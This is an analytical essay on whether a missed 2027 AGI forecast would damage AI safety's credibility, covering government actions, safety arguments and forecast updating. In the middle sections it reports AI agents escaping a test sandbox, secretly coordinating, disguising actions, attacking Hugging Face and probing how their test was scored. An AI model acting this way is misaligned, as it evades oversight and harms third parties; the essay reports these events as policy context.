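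Distrust of AI companies doesn't show distrust of the people who warn about AI. Amodei, for example, runs Anthropic and also warns about AI. Someone who doesn't trust Anthropic to behave well might dismiss his warnings as marketing, or might find them more believable because they seem to go against his interests. Campaigners who have never worked for an AI company might even benefit from public distrust of the industry.

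Steady public concern about AI in 2028 would not show that AI safety's reputation had survived unless polls also measured trust in the field. A poll that asked South Carolinians only whether they feared hurricanes would have missed the fall in officials' credibility after Hurricane Bertha. Without data on trust, it would also be impossible to tell whether people blamed only those in AI safety who had named a date for AGI or their more cautious colleagues as well.

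Measuring trust would not be expensive. Once or twice a year, a pollster could ask how much people trust university researchers, company heads, campaign groups and government testers on the dangers of AI. The poll could also ask whether they had heard anyone predict human-level AI by a particular year, and if so, which year. Comparing people who had heard a prediction with people who hadn't would show whether trust fell more among the first group, as the theory implies, though it would not prove that a missed date caused the fall. The first poll would have to take place before the end of 2027 to provide a baseline for polls from 2028 onwards.

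## Whether governments' concern follows AI progress

Governments leave dated records of what they said and did about AI, so researchers can compare their concern with how capable AI was at the time. Officials' concern could depend on how capable they think AI is, on incidents in which AI visibly misbehaves, or on what they and their supporters stand to gain. If it depends mainly on perceived capability, a failed AGI prediction that made AI progress look slow would do serious damage. The record since 2023 suggests that perceived capability is the weakest of these three influences.

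| Date | Government action | AI at the time | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley declaration | GPT-4 still new | Perceived capability |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Improving quickly | Commercial interest |
| February 2025 | US and Britain refuse to sign the Paris statement | Improving quickly | Political and commercial interest |
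| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | Improving quickly | Political interest |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | GPT-5 has disappointed many users | Work begun before GPT-5 |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Improving quickly | Probably work begun earlier |
| September 2026 | Trump rejects guardrails, then signs an accord with six companies | Improving quickly, with several incidents | Incidents and political interest |

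### From Bletchley to Paris

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier he had said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. The countries at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No AI had yet caused a disaster, so officials were reacting to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and experts' warnings about later models. Sunak also had a political motive, because he wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation.

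Governments did less about AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025 than at Bletchley, although AI was much more capable and the predicted arrival of powerful AI was nearer. OpenAI had announced o3, and DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could build a good reasoning model. Yet Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and said that his "country of geniuses" might exist by 2026 or 2027.

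The United States had changed presidents in between, which probably explains more of this than any change in the models. But AI progress may also have made governments less cautious. More capable AI can bring more money and military power, so a government that fears a rival has more reason to want it quickly, and DeepSeek made China look like a close rival.

Even high concern did not always lead to action. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. Congress did little to follow up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

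### State laws that advanced while AI seemed to slow

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, wanted states to remain free to protect children and musicians, and many senators who voted with her had probably never thought about AGI.

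The decisions of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, are the clearest evidence against the idea that concern follows progress. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, 17 days earlier. Exactly a year after the veto, and less than eight weeks after GPT-5 disappointed many people, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. If he had followed the mood about AI progress, he would have been more likely to sign the first bill and veto the second.

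SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. These duties cost companies much less than SB 1047 would have, and Anthropic supported the bill. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto published its recommendations in June 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

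New York followed a similar course. In December 2025, while newspapers were still debating whether AI was overhyped, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Kathy Hochul nevertheless signed the RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers, later that month. Illinois's SB 315 dates from July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack probably didn't affect legislators' votes, since their session normally finishes at the end of May.

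Some members of Congress also kept worrying about AI after GPT-5 was released. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (October 2025) quotes Representative Don Beyer endorsing a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had dismissed the fear of imminent AGI two months earlier.

State laws can take a year or more to write, and few legislators will abandon one because the news about AI has been dull for two months. Bills already being written in early 2028 would therefore probably survive a missed AGI prediction. But the missed prediction could discourage legislators from starting new bills, and that drop would not be visible until 2029.

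### What officials cited after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this later that month. On 26 August, METR published an independent assessment, for which two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

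Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation on 9 September with a six-page letter to Sam Altman. He cited METR's findings on how the agents had worked together and disguised some of their actions. He also accused OpenAI of knowing about the misbehaviour and letting the tests continue, although METR had not determined when OpenAI found out.

Two other senators, both Democrats, also cited the incident and made requests that do not depend on when AGI will arrive. Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that the AI agents had used public websites to coordinate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

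However, the incident alone did not produce the rush of concern in Congress. The attack had been public since July without causing anything similar, although Congress was away for much of August. Jacob Coxon posted his end-of-the-decade warning on 8 September. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by 11 September dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

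Hawley sent his letter the day after Coxon's post. His staff had probably been preparing it for longer, but he also used the new warnings. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes him as drawing on warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case. A prediction with a date therefore seems to have moved more legislators in three days than the incident had in six weeks. The prediction might have moved far fewer if the incident had not already made it believable, and the two came too close together to separate their effects.

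Legislators proposed widely different responses. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, while Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Republican Nathaniel Moran warned that "we need AI to flourish". Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on only one related bill, which concerned data centres. On 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

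### From no guardrails to a voluntary accord

Trump reacted to the same events by defending the industry. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner (2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*) counted this as his third such rejection in three days. In another post that day, Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Hindustan Times, *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*). Share prices had fallen that morning at the prospect of slower AI growth.

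Trump agreed with the people warning about AI that it was extremely powerful, but he took that as a reason to build it faster than China. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. He did not argue that the forecasts were wrong. If AGI fails to arrive in 2027, he will lose part of his argument too.

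Donald Trump's policy was less hostile to oversight than his posts. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office in 2025, but in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, he issued a more detailed order of his own. His administration had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

On 29 September Trump promised to "never stifle" AI, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Later that day he announced an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and supervision by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, but it leaves open the possibility of making its terms law, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*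 (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

AI had barely improved in the 15 days between Trump's post and the accord, so incidents and politics explain the change better than AI progress does. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of a model that failed its safety tests, several of the executives were asking for a slowdown, and the midterm elections were five weeks away, with voters in both parties angry about data centres. The accord let Trump respond to this pressure without giving up much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

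Trump's approach to China was just as mixed. In late September, after he met President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Within days, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Hawley investigated OpenAI while Trump praised its self-policing, even though they belong to the same party and had seen the same AI systems. AI progress therefore can't explain their disagreement, though it might explain why both were talking about AI.

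### After the METR report

METR published its report on Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November, two days after the midterms, when the elections dominated the news. Its findings were especially relevant to Washington because nearly everything known about the risks had come from companies the administration was encouraging to police themselves, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out.

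A few politicians, including Yassamin Ansari, responded to that month's warnings. The most prominent response was Sanders's Senate speech on 2 December, in which he called AI a national emergency. He said most scientists believed that AI smarter than people "could happen in the very near future", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

Most of Sanders's evidence was less technical than METR's. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Evan Hubinger on the danger, but it mentions neither METR nor the forecasts for 2027. He also cited the Australian prime minister's statement that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's healthcare system, and the British prime minister's statement that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than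 the previous six months. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* adds that he listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email. If some of those disruptions turn out to have ordinary causes, opponents could use that against him long before anyone can judge a forecast about AGI.

A senator cited METR's August assessment in a letter within two weeks. Legislators can easily explain an attack on a company to voters, but a doubling in the growth of a benchmark index takes several minutes to explain, and much of the evidence is secret.

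Meanwhile, advocates of AI laws had started to disagree about how strict those laws should be. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block unsafe models and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before companies could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

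Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they have not agreed on a bill or on whether federal rules should override state laws. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that their sense of urgency grew in early December because of hearings on whether the personal conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could have helped China obtain better chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren said this showed why Congress had to pass laws. Nat Purser, who campaigns for compulsory audits of AI developers, said she was more hopeful than a year earlier because of an engaged public and the new state laws, and neither she nor Warren relied on a date for AGI.

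### Whether politicians have paid for near dates

Politicians who invoke near-term AGI seem to have suffered little political damage so far, mainly because none of the prominent predicted dates has passed. Sunak lost the 2024 election heavily, but he had named no date and the campaign was about other things. Labour, which beat him, had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models.

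Sanders may even have benefited. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes him as building a political strategy around human survival, and *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes that he will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. But voters rewarded opposition to data centres more clearly than fear of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in November they passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres.

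In the same speech he also said that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". He can quote that in his defence if the forecasts for 2027 prove wrong, and his seat is not up for election until 2030. House members who called for urgent action will face voters sooner, in November 2028, less than a year after 2027 ends.

Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, both ran for Congress in 2026. Transformer described their campaigns as a test of whether supporting AI safety ruins a politician's career or wins grassroots support. Technology companies' political funds had reason to make examples of them, while sympathetic donors helped Bores raise $1.2 million on his first day. The races cannot measure the reputational damage from predicting when AGI will arrive, because both candidates were known for transparency laws that do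 not depend on the date.

The clearest sign of reputational damage comes from a senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously in September. The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong, and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. In this case the damage was immediate, years before anyone could check the prediction. Yet the same lawmaker supported setting up a special committee on AI, partly so that staff wouldn't have to learn about the subject themselves.

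## Which arguments for AI safety survive without a date

The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still wanted a special committee on AI, so a legislator can reject a predicted date and still be concerned about AI. Many AI safety researchers also separate the two. They argue that people will probably build AI more capable than themselves at some point, and that nobody knows how to control it. Learning how, and getting rival companies and governments to agree on limits, could take a very long time. Because nobody knows when such AI will arrive either, the work has to begin before the date is known.

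In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Stuart Russell compares AI risk to an asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth decades from now, and says nobody would suggest waiting until the year before impact to think about it.

The asteroid comparison is fair about lead times, but astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive and check each other's results. If deflecting it took 15 years, engineers would know the last year in which they could safely start. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long the preparation will take. This uncertainty makes an early start wiser, but it also lets every government assume it can wait another year.

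In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo counted at least six distinct arguments for prioritising AI safety, and thought someone could believe any one of them without the others. A failed forecast therefore can't refute the whole case, though a sceptic may wonder why people with such different reasons all reached the same conclusion.

### The steps and the objections to them

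*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell 2026) makes a deliberately minimal case for people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. Chappell expects superintelligence eventually, because nothing in principle rules it out and politics won't automatically prevent it. He argues that anyone reasonably uncertain should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Because nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, he concludes that even a 1% chance justifies urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open which precautions. He does name a five-year period, but the probability he assigns to it is so low that five years without superintelligence would hardly count against his argument.

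A commenter called fergusq rejected the 1%, arguing that the chance of superintelligence in any single decade is far smaller. Fergusq didn't see today's language models as a reason to raise the estimate, because they can't work out which skills they lack and learn them efficiently. Most of the ideas behind the models are also old. In 1843, Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated hopes for Charles Babbage's planned computer, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one.

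Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade when AI has surprised nearly everyone, and some experts expect it soon, than in a decade chosen at random, and that Lovelace's contemporaries should also have allowed for rapid progress, while being about 99% sure that it would soon meet an obstacle. Chappell's argument is stronger. A 1% chance of superintelligence is compatible with most periods of excitement leading to less than people hoped. To put the chance far below 1%, fergusq has to be almost certain that current methods are irrelevant. In a survey that fergusq cites, 76% of AI experts said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, but someone who says "unlikely" may well mean 10% or more.

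Another commenter, David Mathers, thinks AGI probably won't arrive within ten years but still takes the risk seriously. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the next century, spreading that evenly gives each decade 2.5%. Cutting the coming decade's share to a fifth of that leaves 0.5%, which Mathers thinks is worth worrying about. Mathers concedes that 25% may be far too high.

Some critics dispute the claim that control is unsolved. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the usual argument into steps and lists the holes she sees. The argument first assumes that a superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it persistently pursues particular outcomes. Companies have an economic reason to build such systems, and training could also produce them by accident. If neither happened, superhuman AI might be more like an excellent adviser, which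 is much harder to lose control of. Since 2022 companies have built agents that pursue tasks for hours, so this objection is weaker than it was. People still dispute whether far more capable agents would resist correction, and the end of 2027 will not settle that question.

Estimates of how long it would take to solve AI safety are mostly guesswork. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter doubted that the past ten years of research had completed a tenth of the work. Another was more hopeful about solving the problem in a hundred years if all other technology stood still. A century would be far too long if most AGI forecasters are right, although more money and help from AI could make the next ten years more productive than the last.

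David Krueger thinks international coordination needs decades. Past treaties are slightly more encouraging. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first nuclear weapons. But neither treaty required countries to hold back a technology they expected their whole economies to depend on.

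Some critics accept most of the argument's steps but reject its conclusion. Even at a 1% chance, fergusq thinks AI safety is a poor use of charitable money, because companies, universities and governments already work on it, and because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. But researchers can learn from current models that disobey instructions, though the lessons may not carry over to later ones. Another commenter put the risk of human extinction within ten years at one in ten million, and supported some investigation but didn't consider it urgent. Chappell's conclusion doesn't follow at that probability, so an argument that doesn't depend on a date still depends on how likely the risk is.

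### What a miss does to a timeline

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 45% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2045, and a 15% chance of arriving later or never. If 2027 ends without AGI, they have to rescale the remaining two figures to add up to 100%. The chance of arrival between 2028 and 2045 rises to 75% (45 ÷ 60), and the chance of later or never rises to 25% (15 ÷ 60).

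This assumes that the missed prediction is not evidence about the years after 2027, which may be wrong. One forum commenter argued that the chances of AGI soon and AGI later are linked, because if companies make their models much larger and see no sign of AGI, the same methods are less likely to work later. Suppose the events of 2027 were twice as likely if AGI is far away as if it is closer. The weight of "later or never" would then double from 15 to 30, and the figures would become 45 ÷ 75, or 60%, and 30 ÷ 75, or 40%.

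The last two columns below assume that the chance for 2028–2045 is spread evenly over the 18 years.

| | AGI in 2028–2045 | Later or never | Chance in the coming year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 45% (and 40% for 2027) | 15% | 40% | End of 2031 |
| After a miss | 75% | 25% | 4.2% | End of 2039 |
| After a miss that doubles the weight of "later or never" | 60% | 40% | 3.3% | End of 2042 |

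The weight on "later or never" would have to triple to make that outcome as likely as arrival by 2045. The weight might instead halve if models improved quickly throughout 2027 and only just fell short, which would put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 86%. A sceptic who had given 2027 only 2%, the years from then to 2045 38%, and "later or never" 60% would learn much less from the miss, moving to 39% for arrival by 2045 and 61% for "later or never".

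On these figures, starting early still makes sense after a miss. Suppose the preparation takes ten years. In January 2027, this person would give a project starting then a 62.5% chance of finishing after AGI arrived. In January 2028, after the miss, the figure for a new project would be 42%, or 33% if the weight of "later or never" had doubled. The miss is good news, but a one-in-three chance of being too late doesn't justify waiting. The harder problem may be that listeners no longer trust the forecaster, who may also be the person telling them that control is unsolved.

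### Policies with and without a deadline

On the same numbers, a missed date would undermine a one-year emergency pause far more than audits running until 2045. Suppose a policy is useful only if AGI arrives while it is in force. The chance that AGI arrives during the pause falls from 40% before the miss to 4.2% after it, so the pause loses about nine-tenths of its expected value. For the audits, the chance falls from 85% to 75%, a loss of about an eighth. Even if the weight of "later or never" doubles, the audits lose less than a third of their expected value.

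| Policy | Dependence on a near date | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause in 2027 or 2028 | Heavy | Companies and countries stopping together |
| Pause that starts when a model passes a danger threshold | Light | Tests that detect the danger in time |
| Indefinite worldwide ban | Light | Near certainty that superhuman AI would be uncontrollable |
| Negotiating an international agreement | Moderate | Rivals being willing to accept inspection |
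| Incident reporting | Light | Companies noticing and admitting incidents |
| Independent audits | Light | Auditors getting enough access |
| Safety research | Light | Findings that carry over to later systems |

As the table suggests, a policy can be drastic without depending on a date. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%, and that both want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Someone who shared that confidence would want the ban whether superintelligence was three years away or thirty. Opponents will have to dispute the claim about control, because an uneventful 2027 would not refute it.

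The expected date of AGI does affect which safety research to fund. If AGI may be a year away, researchers should work on the models companies already have. If it is more likely to arrive in the 2040s, training students and studying basic theory become better investments. A funder who is unsure can pay for some of each.

Zvi distrusts plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, but he also advises against plans that need more time than that. A government could follow this advice by setting up audits and reporting now and agreeing in advance which test results would trigger a pause. It would then have emergency powers ready in 2027 without having to defend an unnecessary emergency in 2028.

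People whose AGI forecasts differ by decades already support some of these policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, was written jointly by members of the AI Futures Project and two of their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to a machine-written abstract, Kapoor and his co-authors recommend transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI. They also oppose letting AI run critical systems on its own or improve itself unmonitored. The two groups can support all of these policies without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

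### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think that AI safety campaigners are wrong about the larger picture. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes what they regard as the median outcome, in which people adopt AI gradually and keep control of it. In slides the World Bank published, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Of preparations for catastrophic risks, he says, "We have work to do but we're on track."

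They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restricting who may have powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences across society. They also warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience now may later have to take harsher and less effective action. Their proposal therefore has some urgency, and a missed AGI date would not weaken it.

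This view is compatible with AGI being possible. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting AGI later than most people do, and only after AI is in wide use. The commenter adds that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked well straight away in 2025 or 2026. That is a clearer test than many supporters of the undated argument have offered.

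If 2027 passes without AGI, economic data may support the normal-technology view more than the missed date does. Hanania already thinks rapid improvement in AI makes the absence of growth and job losses more puzzling. Derek Thompson, a journalist, noted in May 2026 that GDP growth was average and unemployment below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, and that employment and pay for radiologists were still rising. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study that found job postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better.

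Rinehart (2026), in testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, says generative AI seems to resemble the dynamo, whose full effect on productivity came only after firms had reorganised production around it. Growth might therefore lag behind the technology. This is a good reply to Hanania, but Narayanan and Kapoor would also predict such a lag, so it does little to defend anyone who promised an economic transformation within months. Rinehart also compares AI to the microscope, which made research itself more productive. AI safety researchers worry most about this effect on research, since AI could greatly speed up AI research inside a few companies before GDP changed much.

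Slow economic effects don't show that powerful AI would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers, including Thompson, find their framework useful for the economy but are unconvinced by its account of safety. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks the safety claims directly. It argues that people can't set aside a category of risks as "speculative" and that they should prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. If the group's forecasts fail in 2027, it can still make these arguments, because they don't depend on that date.

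Narayanan and Kapoor have also given their own supporters a reason not to make too much of a missed date. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they ask how reliable people's evidence was if one product changed their view of where AI was heading. By the same reasoning, one missed year should not convert many people to the normal-technology view unless it also reveals something about how AI develops.

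### Endless postponement

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted in 2025 that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. If that is right, forecasters who name a new date after each miss will still be doing so in 2030. In the discussion of Chappell's essay, Bouchard also objected that nobody can falsify a claim that AGI has a 2% chance of arriving within a decade. After ten years without AGI, whoever made the claim could still think it was right.

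Bouchard said the same about a 60% chance, which goes too far. Suppose a listener thinks a 60% forecast and a rival forecast of almost zero are equally likely to be right. If the predicted event doesn't happen, the probability that the 60% forecast was right falls from 50% to 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%. For a 2% forecast, it falls only to 49.5%. Bouchard is therefore right about low-probability claims like those the undated argument relies on.

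A forecaster can also postpone a date honestly. In the worked example, the median moves from the end of 2031 to the end of 2039 during 2027, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive that year. A newspaper could report this as an eight-year retreat. Most people who expect AGI soon weight the early years more heavily than an even spread does, so their medians would move less.

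Outsiders should be more suspicious of a forecaster who never lowers the probability of AGI in the near term. If AGI really has a 40% chance of arriving in each coming year, there is less than an 8% chance that five years will pass without it (0.6^5). Forecasters can make this easy to check by publishing their probabilities for later years now. If a forecaster had published the 40%, 45% and 15%, a critic could work out in January 2028 that the median should be about 2039. A new forecast of 2029 would then need new evidence.

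The argument for AI safety is less urgent without a date. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade moved dozens of members of Congress in three days, whereas people had been making the undated argument for years with much less effect. The undated argument did persuade some philosophers and donors. In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that AGI might be more than 50 years away, and he still took its risks seriously. But a legislator who faces an election in two years has little reason to spend money on something that may be 50 years away.

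Some opponents treat an unknown date as a reason for calm. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander mocks the reasoning that nobody can predict anything about AI, so it will be fine. He writes that when people have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes turns out to be soon. This is correct, but the same argument applies to many dangers that never appear, and no government can prepare for all of them. Mathers sensibly suggests taking a technology seriously if some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it and leading scientists think they might succeed. AGI passes that test, unlike most speculative dangers.

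### Incidents in place of dates

Campaigners could base their concern on what AI has already done, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which will stay on record whether or not the forecasts come true. Thompson observes that coal mining and meatpacking went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up, so concern based on accidents also fits how governments have often come to regulate industries.

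But a run of quiet years could weaken this kind of concern too. If serious incidents happened at random about once every two years, a two-year period would pass without any about 37% of the time, and people could easily mistake luck for safety. Companies also fix the particular fault that caused an incident. A better-sealed test environment would stop agents from repeating the July attack, but it wouldn't make them more likely to follow instructions.

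Much of the undated argument also concerns risks that incidents don't capture. A coal-mine explosion was a disaster, but the country survived it and inspectors could study the cause. If people lost control of a far more capable AI, they might have no chance to correct the mistake. Chappell also worries about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence to AI. They might hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, without any event that would count as an incident.

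A legislator who accepts only incidents as evidence will therefore find good reasons for reporting rules and audits, but fewer for an international agreement about systems that nobody has built. To support that agreement, the legislator would also have to believe that stronger AI would be harder to control. Reports of near misses could help, especially if they showed whether models obey more or less as they become more capable.
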